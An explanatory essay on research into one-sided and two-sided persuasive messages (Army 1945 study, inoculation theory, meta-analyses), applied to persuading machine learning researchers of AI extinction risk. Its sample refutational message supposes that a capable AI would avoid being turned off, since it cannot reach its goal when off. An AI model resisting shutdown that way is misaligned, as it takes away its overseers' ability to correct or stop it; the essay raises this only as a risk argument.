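# Two-sided messages in AI risk persuasion experiments

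## One-sided and two-sided messages

In persuasion research, a one-sided message gives only the arguments for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also presents arguments against it. Psychologists have compared the two in experiments since 1945, on subjects ranging from the American war against Japan to homeopathy. This work has led to the practical advice that writers should raise readers' objections themselves when those readers are educated and start out doubtful.

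This advice is useful to people who warn about the dangers of advanced AI, because the readers they most want to convince include machine learning researchers, who are highly educated and often have counterarguments ready. But nobody appears to have randomly given machine learning researchers one-sided and two-sided versions of an AI risk argument and compared the results. The only evidence on whether the advice holds for them comes from other topics, other audiences and a few rough tests.

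*Using two-sided messages to combat misinformation* (2025), an overview in the journal *Behavioral Science & Policy*, defines two-sided messages as those that "acknowledge both sides of an issue while still advocating for one". By this definition, an article that sets out both cases and leaves the reader to choose is balanced but not two-sided, because it has no conclusion for the reader to accept or reject. A debate is also different, because it has two speakers and each may present only one side.

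Two-sided messages can be refutational, answering the objections they present, or nonrefutational, leaving them unanswered. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, found that refutational messages were on average slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones across 42 studies, with a correlation of .08 (zero means no difference). Nonrefutational messages were on average slightly less persuasive than one-sided ones across 65 studies, with a correlation of −.05. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990), in *Testing a model of message sidedness*, found the same ordering across 17 different messages.

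These effects are small but have opposite signs, and when weighted by number of studies, the two averages cancel almost exactly. So a claim that two-sided messages work, or that they don't, means very little unless we know which form it refers to.

### One argument in three forms

The AI risk claim is that AI systems more capable than people could slip out of human control and cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently without power over its future. P(doom) is the usual shorthand for the probability a person assigns to such an outcome. The term began among readers of LessWrong, an online forum, and spread widely in 2023 after the release of GPT-4. When the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers that year for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years, the mean answer was 14.4% and the median was 5%. Individual estimates vary more widely.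 Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put his below 0.01%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has put his above 95%.

People who quote a P(doom) often leave out the time frame, what counts as doom, and whether they are assuming that anyone builds human-level AI. Two people with the same number may therefore disagree, and an experimenter testing whether a message changes the number has to keep the wording of the question fixed.

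The example below uses the objection that we can always turn an AI off. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, this is perhaps the most common response among AI researchers, and Alan Turing had already raised the possibility. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of reasons for doubting AI risk, lists it among the technical objections.

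Here is a short argument in its one-sided form:

> AI companies are building systems that pursue goals over long stretches of work with little supervision. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system's goals match what its designers intended. A system more capable than people that pursued the wrong goal could do irreversible harm, up to human extinction. Machine learning researchers should treat this as a serious problem now.

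The nonrefutational version has one extra sentence, in italics. Everything else stays as it was:

> AI companies are building systems that pursue goals for long periods with little supervision. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system's goals match what its designers intended. A system more capable than people that pursued the wrong goal could do irreversible harm, up to human extinction. *Many researchers object that we can always turn a system off if it behaves badly.* Machine learning researchers should treat this as a serious problem now.

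The refutational version keeps that sentence and adds a reply:

> AI companies are building systems that pursue goals for long periods with little supervision. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system's goals match what its designers intended. A system more capable than people, pursuing the wrong goal, could do irreversible harm, up to human extinction. *Many researchers object that we can always turn a system off if it behaves badly. But a system cannot reach its goal once it is off, so a capable one would tend to avoid being turned off, and a company that depends on the system's revenue would be slow to turn it off.* Machine learning researchers should treat this as a serious problem now.

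The nonrefutational version gives readers a reason to reject its conclusion and doesn't rebut that reason. According to O'Keefe, such messages perform poorly because the advocate has in effect made the other side's case.

The refutational version acknowledges an objection, but it is also longer than the one-sided version, and its reply to the objection is a new argument for the conclusion. If it is more persuasive, the reason might be that readers appreciated the author's openness or that they had one more argument to consider. The nonrefutational version acknowledges the objection without replying to it, so it adds much less besides candor. This makes it useful to a researcher, even though no sensible advocate would choose it.

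"Refutational" also describes only the form of a message, not the quality of its reply. The first half of the reply above assumes that future systems will have goals, which some researchers deny. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI experts, included the statement that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own. A reader who agrees with that statement has no reason to be persuaded by an argument about systems working around switches.

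The second half of the reply depends only on ordinary incentives in the company, not on the machine having goals. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, makes this argument, saying that the strongest systems run in corporate data centers and that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers another reply that would suit the same reader, which is that a system that becomes powerful fast enough leaves people no time to react. The post also raises the question of who "we" are and how we would agree to unplug anything. An experiment that used only one of these replies would test that reply along with the two-sided form, and might get a different result with another reply.

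To compare the three versions, an experimenter would randomly assign each participant to read one of them. The participants who receive the same version make up one arm of the experiment. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them that is too large to be due to chance must come from the messages.

### What counts as success

A message can do at least three separate things for its author, and writers on persuasion often run them together.

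Belief change is a shift toward the message's conclusion. An experimenter might ask for each participant's P(doom) before and after reading, or for agreement with a statement on a five-point scale. Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy readers judge the author to be. Resistance to later counterarguments is how well a belief holds up when somebody attacks it afterwards, and an experimenter can only measure it by staging the attack. (Making a belief more resistant by presenting and refuting weakened objections beforehand has a name, inoculation.)

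A researcher whose P(doom) is 1% might read the nonrefutational version, decide that the author is unusually fair-minded, and still say 1%. The message made the author more credible without changing her belief. A second researcher might go from 5% to 10% after reading the one-sided version, then drop back to 5% a week later when a colleague asks, "Couldn't you just turn it off?" The message changed his belief but didn't prepare him to answer the objection. A third might find the refutational version no more convincing than the one-sided one at first, but keep her estimate when the colleague raises the objection, because she has seen it before and remembers the reply.

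Real experiments have also found that a message can improve one outcome without improving another, as with the invented readers above. Xu and Petty (2024), in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes*, ran three studies with 963 participants and found that two-sided messages could make people with strong attitudes more open to contrary positions. The benefit was in self-reported openness, and attitudes did not show the same benefit. An advocate may see openness as a useful first step, but reporting it as persuasion would be a mistake. In advertising, some studies have found that two-sided ads raise the advertiser's credibility but lower people's intention to buy, while others have found that intentions rise too.

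A recent set of experiments on homeopathy is closer to the AI case, because every participant in the main analyses began by disagreeing with the message. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 participants in total. Believers in homeopathy read two texts, one describing individual studies that seemed to show it working and the other explaining the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. In the first two experiments, some participants read about the favorable studies first and others about the consensus, and everyone rated the trustworthiness of homeopathy research after each text.

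Believers who read the favorable studies first rated that research as more trustworthy, and after reading both texts they were more likely to say that homeopathy is not effective. Acknowledging the reader's side early may not explain this result by itself, because in the third experiment the effect of order did not appear when the experimenters left out the trust question between the two texts. People who had just called the research trustworthy probably felt some pressure to stay consistent when the same research contradicted their beliefs. The two-sided messages also did no better at changing reported beliefs than a message that gave only the consensus.

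This is evidence from one topic, and trust in a field of research is not quite the same as trust in a message's author. Still, it is a fairly direct case of an initially opposed audience, meaning people who disagreed with the conclusion before they saw the message, and the two-sided message did not shift their beliefs more than the one-sided message did. Anyone designing an AI risk version should also know that asking readers halfway through how far they trust the evidence can change the beliefs they report at the end.

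### Two explanations for why sidedness might matter

According to the discounting hypothesis, when readers know that a question is controversial and a message treats it as settled, they conclude that the author is either ignorant of the dispute or hiding it. They then trust both the author and the arguments less. A message that deals with the objections avoids this. Readers who already agree can notice an omission as easily as those who don't, so the hypothesis predicts that such a message should be more persuasive to both groups.

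Readers will discount a one-sided message for leaving out opposing arguments only if they know the topic is controversial. Someone who has never heard anybody doubt AI risk won't notice the omission. Machine learning researchers plainly know about the controversy, so if any group discounts one-sided messages, it should be them.

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, describes how people process persuasive messages. "Elaboration" means the amount of thinking a person does about the issue, and researchers often measure it by asking people to list the thoughts they had. Under this model, two-sided messages should work better than one-sided messages for opposed audiences and worse for favorable ones. Opposed readers already have objections in mind, and if the message ignores them, the readers rehearse them while reading and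 their views barely change. Answering the objections leaves readers less to rehearse. Favorable readers weren't thinking of objections, so a two-sided message introduces some.

Both explanations therefore predict the same belief change among skeptics. If an experiment recruited only skeptical researchers and found that the two-sided version persuaded them more, it would support the practical advice but not show why it works. Separating the explanations by belief change requires favorable readers too, and the meta-analyses of the older experiments tested them this way. Measuring source credibility would also help. Under the discounting hypothesis, the whole effect depends on how credible readers find the author, so readers of the one-sided version should rate the author as less credible. The elaboration account doesn't require any change in how readers see the author.

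O'Keefe also reports that, under the elaboration model, strong arguments gain a larger advantage over weak ones when people scrutinize a message more closely. Knowledge of a topic and personal stake in it both affect how closely people scrutinize. A machine learning researcher reading about the dangers of machine learning has plenty of both, so a good answer to the off-switch objection should help more, and a bad one hurt more, than with a casual reader.

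### The claim about skeptical readers

In *The Social Psychology of Veganism*, Wrenn advises animal activists to consider two-sided appeals for people who aren't vegan, and says one-sided appeals may strengthen vegans' attitudes more. The claim examined here adds education to initial attitude, predicting that educated and initially skeptical readers should respond better to two-sided messages. Education is included because educated people are more likely to know the counterarguments already, or to think of them even when the message omits them.

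Machine learning researchers seem to be a suitable audience for two-sided messages. They are well educated, and the off-switch objection is common enough among them that an author can predict it. It is less clear whether they are skeptical. In Field's survey, 77% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which suggests that the audience is not hostile.

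Whether readers oppose a message depends on its conclusion, and a reader who rejects one conclusion may accept a weaker one on the same subject. The example above concludes that researchers should treat AI risk as a serious problem, and most of Field's experts would probably agree before reading it. If it concluded instead that AI will probably cause human extinction, most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey would disagree, since at least half of them put the probability at 5% or lower. On the elaboration account, the same researchers could respond better to the one-sided version of the first message and to the two-sided version of the second.

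## The first experiments, 1945 and 1953

The advice about educated and doubtful audiences goes back to a wartime study. In early 1945 the US Army worried that soldiers were too optimistic about an early end to the war, and issued a directive to impress on them how much work remained. The producers of its orientation programs often debated whether to mention the other side's arguments. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield tested this for the War Department and published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). Schramm (1960) reprinted their chapter in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*.

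### The Army experiment

The experiment compared two radio programs in which a commentator concluded that the war against Japan would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided program ran for about 15 minutes and covered the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the large part of its army that American troops hadn't yet fought, and the determination of its people. The two-sided program included all of this in the same form and added about four minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority, Japan's shipping losses, and the chance to concentrate all forces on Japan once Germany fell.

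The commentator mentioned each advantage where it was relevant but never made the strongest possible case for a short war. The commentator argued, in effect, that the job would be hard even with these advantages. The program is hard to classify as refutational or nonrefutational because the commentator answered the objections as a group, by weighing them and keeping to the conclusion, but the published description includes no reply to any particular one.

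In the first week of April 1945, the men of eight training companies filled out what they took to be a general War Department survey. One question asked how long they thought the Pacific war would last after victory in Europe. The following week, during their orientation hour, eight platoons heard the one-sided program, eight heard the two-sided one, and eight heard neither, as a control group. The experimenters had picked the platoons at random, one from each company for each program. Immediately after listening, the men answered the question again, on a form that supposedly asked for their opinion of the program. The men did not give their names, so the experimenters matched each man's two forms by details such as his date of birth and schooling. Many men missed one of the sessions, which left 214 in each program group and 197 in the control group.

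Both programs changed opinions about equally. The share of men who expected the war to last more than a year and a half rose from 37% to 59% among those who heard the one-sided program and from 38% to 59% among those who heard the two-sided one. In the control group it fell from 36% to 34% (Severin and Tankard, *Communication Theories*, 1979).

The experimenters had suspected that men who disagreed with the commentator would react differently, because they might rehearse their own arguments while listening and resent hearing none of them. So they split the sample by initial opinion, counting a man as opposed if he had guessed less than two years. (Severin and Tankard put the line at a year and a half or less, which is equivalent if the men answered in half years.) For each group, they calculated the percentage who lengthened their estimate by at least half a year minus the percentage who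 shortened it, then subtracted the same net figure for the control group.

| Group | One-sided program | Two-sided program | Two-sided lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initially opposed | 36% | 48% | +12 |
| Initially in agreement | 52% | 23% | −29 |
| Did not finish high school | 46% | 31% | −15 |
| Finished high school | 35% | 49% | +14 |
| Did not finish, opposed | 44% | 51% | +7 |
| Did not finish, in agreement | 64% | −3% | −67 |
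| Finished, opposed | 30% | 44% | +14 |
| Finished, in agreement | 39% | 54% | +15 |

The overall difference could be close to zero because the gaps in the first two rows nearly cancel when weighted by group size. About three-quarters of the men were initially opposed, and the two-sided program's 12-point lead among them adds about 9 points to the overall difference. Its 29-point deficit among the other quarter takes away about 7. If half the men had agreed from the start, the same gaps would have put the one-sided program 8 or 9 points ahead. The schooling gaps of +14 and −15 also nearly cancel, since the two groups were about equal in size.

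### How much the subgroups can support

Among high school graduates, in the bottom half of the table, the two-sided program led by 14 points with men who disagreed and by 15 with men who agreed, so their initial opinion made no visible difference. This doesn't fit very well with how people usually summarize the study, which is that two-sided messages suit opponents and one-sided messages suit supporters. The two-sided program did worse only with men who had not finished high school and already expected a long war. The researchers suspected that these men might never have considered the American advantages until the commentator listed them.

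Each program's figure for this group comes from roughly 27 listeners (half of 214 is 107, and a quarter of that is about 27). The authors warned that results for such small groups were very unstable, but they also calculated that a gap as large as 67 points would occur by chance less than once in 100 tries. The gap is probably real, though its true size could be very different.

The men who most resemble skeptical machine learning researchers are the graduates who disagreed, but the evidence about them is weaker. There were perhaps 80 per program. Even if we treat the net figures as simple percentages and the men as independent, chance would produce a 14-point gap more than one time in 20. The men weren't independent either. The experimenters assigned whole platoons, and men who live and train together pick up the same rumors about the war, so 80 of them provide less information than 80 men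 assigned individually.

The better-educated half of this sample had finished high school, and some had gone further. A researcher with a doctorate in machine learning, reading about machine learning, is far outside that range. The Army study gives a reason to test the advice on such readers, but it doesn't show that the advice holds for them.

Taken at face value, the graduates' results fit the discounting hypothesis better than the elaboration account, because the two-sided program did better with supporters as well as opponents. But if the discounting hypothesis were right, listeners should also have found the two-sided program more trustworthy, and they didn't on the experimenters' closest measure of trust.

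### The omitted objection

The men rated the two-sided program as less complete than the one-sided program, although the experimenters had expected the opposite. A net 54% of those who heard the two-sided program said it did a good job of giving the facts, against 61% for the one-sided program. A net 42% said it took all the important facts into account, against 48% for the one-sided program.

The experimenters' explanation was that neither program mentioned Russia. Less than a week before the men heard the programs, the Soviet Union had announced that it would not renew its nonaggression pact with Japan, and many soldiers now hoped for Russian help. The experimenters had known from the start that the programs could not take a stand on Russian help, but they hadn't expected listeners to notice the omission more in the program that otherwise covered both sides. When asked which important topics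 were missing, 23% of the two-sided program's listeners wrote in Russian aid, compared with 13% of the one-sided program's.

They then divided the men who expected a short war by whether they were counting on a great deal of Russian help. Among the men counting on Russia, 53% of those who heard the one-sided program and 37% of those who heard the two-sided program said it did a good job with the facts. Among the others, the figures were 56% and 61%. The two-sided program's advantage in changing opinions was 7 points among the men counting on Russia and 16 points among the rest.

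The researchers concluded that a message that tries to cover both sides must include all the important objections, or it may "boomerang". Listeners accept an openly one-sided message as the case for one view and mind its omissions less. Once a message raises some objections, they expect it to raise the rest.

This explanation is plausible, but the authors arrived at it after a result they hadn't predicted. With only 66 to 86 men in each group, chance could easily produce the difference between leads of 7 and 16 points. The ratings of the facts are better evidence, and so is a pretest on 347 infantry reinforcements in March 1945, when Russian aid was less in the news. Those men did rate the two-sided program as more complete, and they noticed the omission about equally often in both versions.

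The men counting on Russia also thought less of the two-sided program's facts, but they were no less persuaded by it. So even in this first experiment, listeners' opinion of a message did not match its effect on their beliefs.

A two-sided message about AI risk could put off readers if it omits their main objection. Suppose a writer answers the off-switch objection at length, but the reader never found it convincing and instead doubts that current methods will lead to human-level AI. She may conclude that the writer answered the easy objection and avoided the hard one, which might annoy her more than a plainly one-sided message would have.

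The Army had no good answer to the hard point, which is a difficult position for any writer. Stanchi, in *Playing with Fire*, reviewed persuasion research for lawyers deciding whether to raise damaging information themselves. She concluded that an advocate generally gains by volunteering it early and rebutting it in depth, but may do better to keep quiet when the rebuttal is weak. Some trial lawyers would keep quiet more often, because they think jurors expect an advocate to present her best case and so assume that any bad fact she mentions must be important. The soldiers' reaction suggests that keeping quiet can also hurt the writer's case when the audience already knows the objection.

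The opposite mistake is to raise an objection the audience has never heard. In a thesis on this question, Weston gave undergraduates an attitude toward a topic and some arguments for it, then a week later showed them messages that argued the other way. The messages differed in structure and in how familiar their arguments were. Weston advised that a two-sided message to an opposed audience should avoid objections the audience doesn't already know. This agrees with the earlier guess about the less educated soldiers. The risk is probably small with machine learning researchers, since there can't be many common objections they haven't heard.

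### Counterpropaganda a week later

The Army experimenters measured opinions within minutes of the broadcast, so they couldn't tell how long the changes would last or whether they would hold up against opposing arguments. Lumsdaine and Irving Janis studied these questions in an experiment published in 1953. According to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, high school students heard a recorded radio program in which a commentator argued that the Soviet Union would not be able to produce atomic bombs in quantity for at least five years.

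In the one-sided version, the commentator argued that Soviet scientists lacked some crucial secrets, that Soviet espionage was ineffective and that the country had too little industry. The two-sided version kept the same arguments and conclusion but added that the Soviet Union had uranium mines in Siberia and many first-rate scientists, and that its industry had grown since the war. A week later, half of each group heard a different speaker argue that the Soviet Union had probably developed the bomb already and would be producing it in large quantities within two years. Some of this speaker's arguments had not come up in the two-sided program.

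The students estimated how long large-scale production would take, once several weeks before the first program and again at the end. Severin and Tankard give the net percentage who moved toward the first commentator's conclusion:

| First program | No counterpropaganda | Counterpropaganda a week later |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 64% | 2% |
| Two-sided | 69% | 61% |

Without counterpropaganda, the two versions did about equally well, as in the Army study. After counterpropaganda, the one-sided program lost almost all of its effect, while the two-sided program kept most of its.

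Lumsdaine and Janis argued that listeners to the two-sided program had already considered the opposing arguments when they accepted the conclusion, which gave them a basis for discounting those arguments later. That would explain why the advantage appeared only after the attack. Until someone challenged the conclusion, the students had no use for the extra information, and both groups had the same reasons to agree. When the second speaker brought up the Soviet Union's strengths, the one-sided group had to weigh them for the first time, without having heard how someone could know about them and still expect a long delay.

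Another explanation, the discounting hypothesis, is that the one-sided group stopped trusting the first commentator when they learned of the controversy a week later. The four percentages can't distinguish this explanation from Lumsdaine and Janis's.

The 59-point gap is very large for this field and is unlikely to be repeated with AI researchers. The participants were high school students forecasting the progress of a secret foreign weapons program, and few of them can have had firm views about it. The experimenters also didn't select students who disagreed with the conclusion, so the result concerns how well a new belief survives and is no evidence that two-sided messages are better at persuading opponents.

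### Inoculation theory

Lumsdaine and Janis called the listeners who had heard the two-sided message "inoculated". The psychologist William McGuire, working with Demetrios Papageorgis, turned the comparison into a theory. One practical concern behind this research was that many Americans captured in the Korean War had apparently given up basic beliefs rather quickly in prison camps.

McGuire started with beliefs that nobody around us disputes. We have no practice in defending them, so they can be easy to overturn, much as a body raised without germs is vulnerable to its first infection. Doctors can strengthen such a body with good food and rest, or expose it to a weakened germ so that it builds its own defenses. A supportive message, which gives the person more arguments for what she already believes, is like the food and rest, while a message that presents objections to the belief and refutes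 them is like the weakened germ.

The refuted objections are supposed to work in two steps. The objections first create threat, which in this theory means that the person realizes her belief is open to attack. This gives her a reason to prepare a defense, which she lacks if she thinks her belief is obviously true. The refutations then give her material and practice for arguing back when a real attack comes.

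McGuire (1961) used the same reasoning to explain why supportive messages do so little alone. He argued that people ignore arguments for beliefs that already seem obvious. But he predicted that the same arguments would help alongside refuted objections, because learning that the belief was vulnerable would shock people into taking an interest in them.

Banas and Rains tested the theory in a 2010 meta-analysis of 54 cases. Inoculation messages produced more resistance to later attacks than supportive messages or no message did. The comparison with supportive messages is the useful one here because those messages are one-sided and argue for what their audience already believes. Refuting one set of objections protected people about equally well whether the later attack used those objections or different ones.

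The evidence for the first step is much weaker. Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance when threat was greater. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) reports a two-phase experiment on New Year's resolutions in which inoculation messages created threat but not resistance. People who read them were no more resistant than people who had read no message, whether measured by general attitude, confidence or intention to keep the resolution. Some threat may still be necessary, but creating it is not enough. A writer would therefore have little reason to use space alarming readers about coming attacks instead of refuting them.

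### Readers with skeptical colleagues

Resistance to counterarguments matters in the AI case because machine learning researchers are likely to hear them from colleagues. A researcher who has read only the arguments for AI risk is in much the same position as the students who heard the one-sided program.

A reader's colleagues are harder to resist than a second radio program. They can answer her replies, she may respect their judgment more than the author's, and she will keep seeing them. An experiment with one scripted attack a week later, like Lumsdaine and Janis's, would capture only part of this.

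Inoculation can also work against the advocate. Some researchers probably first heard the AI risk argument in a weak form, perhaps as a story about robots turning on their makers, along with a colleague's reasons for dismissing it. If the theory is right, they would already be more resistant when they read a better version of the argument, though nobody seems to have tested this.

McGuire's theory concerns beliefs that people already hold, and a skeptic doesn't yet hold the belief that the message is meant to protect. This may also explain why the experiments seem to conflict on how complete a message should be. Banas and Rains's results suggest that a message can protect a belief without anticipating every objection, while the Army study suggests that leaving out an important one weakens the message. But the soldiers counting on Russia had their objection in mind while they listened, and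 it was a reason not to accept the conclusion in the first place. An author writing for skeptics therefore has more reason to look for the objections they hold now than to guess which ones their colleagues will raise later.

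## What the meta-analyses found

The Army study and the Soviet bomb study each covered one topic and one kind of audience, and some of the Army study's most interesting figures came from a few dozen men. Psychologists and communication researchers have since run around a hundred more comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect and look for conditions that change it.

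The two main meta-analyses of two-sided messages date from 1991 and 1999. Both separated refutational from nonrefutational messages and tested whether the audience's starting opinion matters. Neither author concluded that it matters much, which is a problem for the usual advice to use two-sided messages with skeptical readers.

### How to read the numbers

Experimenters measure persuasion in different ways, so the meta-analyses convert every result to a common effect size, r, which is the correlation between the version people received and how persuasive it was. The value of r is positive when the two-sided version was more persuasive and negative when the one-sided version was.

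Small correlations are easier to picture as success rates. If equal numbers of people read each version and half of all the readers are persuaded, r is the difference between the two success rates. An r of .08 then means that the two-sided version persuades 54 readers in 100 and the one-sided version persuades 46. An author who tried each version on ten colleagues would have almost no chance of noticing that difference.

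The effect size also doesn't measure how persuasive either message is on its own. In the Army experiment, both programs changed many men's minds, and the difference between their effects was close to zero.

The analyst then averages the effect sizes, usually giving larger studies more weight. If an experiment with 400 participants yields an r of .10 and another with 100 participants yields −.10, weighting by participants gives an average of .06. Some analysts use a random-effects method, which assumes that the true effect differs from one study to the next and so gives small studies a little more weight.

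The analyst next checks for heterogeneity, meaning that the results differ from each other by more than chance would produce. If they do, the analyst sorts the studies by a feature that might explain the differences, called a moderator. A good moderator creates groups that have different averages and whose studies mostly agree with each other. Sorting by initial attitude creates groups with different averages, but the studies within each group don't agree closely enough.

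### Allen's 26 studies

Mike Allen (1991), in *Meta-analysis Comparing Effectiveness of One and Two-Sided Messages*, pooled 26 studies:

| Two-sided messages compared with one-sided | Studies | Participants | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26 | 7,547 | .041 |
| Refutational | 19 | 5,624 | .076 |
| Nonrefutational | 6 | 1,819 | −.060 |

An r of .076 corresponds to success rates of about 54% for the refutational version and 46% for the one-sided version. When the nonrefutational version is compared with the one-sided version, the rates are about 47% and 53%.

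The overall average mostly reflects which kind of message researchers chose to study. About three-quarters of the participants were in refutational studies, so the average was positive. With an even split, the average would have been .008.

No experiment in Allen's meta-analysis tested all three message types together. The refutational and nonrefutational averages therefore come from different experiments, which may also have differed in topic, audience and quality of writing. Any of these differences could have produced some of the gap between the averages.

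Allen and colleagues had already tested this pattern directly in a 1990 experiment with three replications, which they designed after Jackson and Allen saw it in a 1987 meta-analysis. Their 17 messages produced the same ranking, with one-sided messages in the middle, so the pattern probably isn't due to which topics happened to get which treatment.

### Opposed and favorable audiences

Allen also sorted the studies by whether the audience already opposed or favored the conclusion. The average r was .082 for opposed audiences and .002 for favorable ones. At first sight, this supports the usual advice well, since two-sided messages had an advantage with opponents but not with supporters.

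Allen nevertheless rejected initial attitude as the moderator, because the results within both groups of studies were still heterogeneous. Experiments on opposed audiences, for example, had different results, so something other than initial attitude was making two-sided messages succeed with some opponents and fail with others.

Differences in message type could even have created the gap between the audiences. Suppose that experimenters who recruited opponents nearly always wrote refutational messages, while those who recruited supporters used refutational and nonrefutational messages about equally often. Based on the averages in the table, we would then expect an r of about .076 for opponents and .008 for supporters, even if every audience responded to each type of message in the same way. Those values are very close to what Allen found, but the averages alone can't show whether this happened.

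If message type is what matters, the advice changes, and a writer would refute objections rather than leave them unanswered, for skeptics and supporters alike. The average of .002 also suggests that hearing the other side does supporters little harm, contrary to the worry that a two-sided message will create doubts in people who had none.

Allen's result doesn't prove that skeptics and supporters respond alike. The gap between the two audiences is .08, about as large as the advantage of refutation itself. When the main effect is this small, a real difference between audiences would also be small and hard to separate from other variation among 26 studies.

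### O'Keefe's larger set

O'Keefe's 1999 random-effects meta-analysis produced the averages of .08 for refutational messages and −.05 for nonrefutational ones. It has about four times as many comparisons as Allen's, and its averages are close to his. In a separate analysis of source credibility, O'Keefe found that it also mattered whether the message was a consumer advertisement.

| Two-sided message | Topic | Credibility, compared with one-sided | Persuasiveness, compared with one-sided |
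|---|---|---|---|
| Refutational | Not advertising | Higher | Higher |
| Nonrefutational | Not advertising | No significant difference | Lower |
| Refutational | Advertising | No significant difference (few studies) | No significant difference (few studies) |
| Nonrefutational | Advertising | Higher | No significant difference |

Much of the popular belief that admitting a weakness wins people over comes from advertising, the last row. Advertisers who volunteer a flaw in their product do seem more honest, probably because nobody expects it, but their ads were no more persuasive. Outside advertising, admitting a weakness without answering it didn't improve credibility either. An essay on AI risk is closer to the messages in the first two rows, where admitting a weakness helps only if the message also refutes it.

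O'Keefe then looked at the moderators that writers on persuasion often mention, including the audience's education and initial position, and found that they appeared to have no substantial influence on the effects of sidedness. This is the most direct pooled evidence on the claim about educated skeptics, and it counts against that claim. It is also harder to dismiss than Allen's figures because it draws on more studies.

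The claim could still be partly true, since "no substantial influence" on an effect of .08 is compatible with a modest difference between audiences. Participants in persuasion experiments also tend to have fairly similar levels of education. Similar responses from high school graduates and college students would be weak evidence of how people with doctorates respond when reading about their own field.

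Some later work also points the other way. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* (2026), a paper on health misinformation, cites an experiment in which two-sided corrections worked especially well on people who held the mistaken belief more strongly, partly because they appreciated the acknowledgment and found the source more credible. One experiment shouldn't outweigh a hundred, but this one may have tested something more specific, because a correction acknowledges a belief the reader holds, while many two-sided messages acknowledge whatever objections the author thought of.

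### How the two explanations fared

The elaboration account predicts that two-sided messages do better than one-sided ones with opponents and worse with supporters. This is its main prediction about who benefits, and it has not held up well. Allen found the predicted advantage with opponents but no difference with supporters, and O'Keefe found that the effect varied little between audiences.

The discounting hypothesis predicts a benefit for both supporters and opponents, but Allen found almost none for supporters (.002). The hypothesis fits O'Keefe's results better. Outside advertising, refutational messages gained both credibility and persuasiveness, as the hypothesis predicts, and the audience's initial attitude made little difference.

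But two rows of the table conflict with the hypothesis's claim that sidedness affects persuasion through credibility. In advertising, nonrefutational messages were more credible than one-sided messages but no more persuasive. On other topics, they were less persuasive even though their credibility did not fall. Something other than credibility must be lowering persuasion, and the obvious candidate is the unanswered objection.

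Together, the two influences would explain the results in the three rows with enough studies. In nonrefutational ads, the gain in credibility and the harm from the unanswered objection roughly cancel. Nonrefutational messages on other topics have the harm but not the gain. In refutational messages, the reply to the objection removes the harm, and the author also looks more credible. This explanation was proposed after the results were known, so it needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

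It is also unclear how much credibility an author gains by raising objections when readers already know the topic is disputed. Allen suggested that these readers give less credit because they see raising objections as routine rather than as voluntary honesty. The discounting hypothesis implies nearly the opposite, since readers can penalize a one-sided message for hiding a controversy only if they know about it. For machine learning researchers reading about AI risk, Allen's suggestion predicts a small gain in credibility and the discounting hypothesis predicts a larger one.

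In *The impact of refutation on credibility*, 853 Belgian teenagers each read one of eight two-sided messages against binge drinking or marijuana. The researchers chose binge drinking because teenagers saw it as clearly bad, and marijuana because they were more divided about it. With factual arguments, refuting the opposing point raised the source's credibility from 4.83 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale for binge drinking, but made no reliable difference for marijuana (5.15 against 5.21). With emotional arguments, refutation made no reliable difference for binge drinking but made the marijuana message itself more credible.

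A factual argument on a disputed topic is the combination most like an AI risk essay for researchers, and refuting the objection did not raise the source's credibility in that case. However, every message in this experiment was two-sided, so the experiment did not test whether leaving the objection out lowers credibility, as the discounting hypothesis predicts.

### What to expect from the next message

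The average effect of a design choice across many messages can differ from its effect in the single message a writer is usually working on. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, examined this difference for 30 choices, such as whether to tell a story or use humor, by reanalyzing 30 meta-analyses containing 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants.

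The analysis of sidedness used O'Keefe's 107 results, from 20,111 participants. The average effect was r = −.002, the closest to zero of the 30 message choices. The 95% confidence interval ran from −.035 to .030, and the 95% prediction interval from −.277 to .273.

The confidence interval is the range of plausible values for the average effect. It is narrow because there are many studies, so we can be fairly sure that the average across both types of two-sided message is near zero. The prediction interval is the range in which we expect the effect of a new, similar study to fall, and more studies will not narrow it much if the true effects vary. The next two-sided message might have a success rate of 64%, against 36% for its one-sided counterpart, or the reverse.

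A positive average doesn't guarantee a gain either. In the same review, messages that spell out their arguments have an average effect of .138, with a confidence interval entirely above zero. But the prediction interval runs from −.113 to .372, so some explicit messages can be expected to do worse than vaguer ones. Of the 30 prediction intervals, 28 included both positive and negative values.

The row for sidedness combines refutational and nonrefutational messages. A rough calculation suggests that refutational messages alone would be only slightly more dependable. If refutational effects average .08 and nonrefutational ones −.05, the difference between the two types accounts for about a fifth of the variation in true effects. If the remaining variation is equally large for both types and roughly normally distributed, the prediction interval for refutational messages would run from about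 −.17 to .33, and the one-sided version would be more persuasive in about one new comparison out of four.

The other results in the review make this estimate plausible. When O'Keefe and Hoeken restricted the studies to a single condition, such as one type of audience or message, 90 of 93 prediction intervals still included both positive and negative values, as did 211 of 214 when they combined two conditions. The averages may also be too high, since studies that find small differences are less likely to be published.

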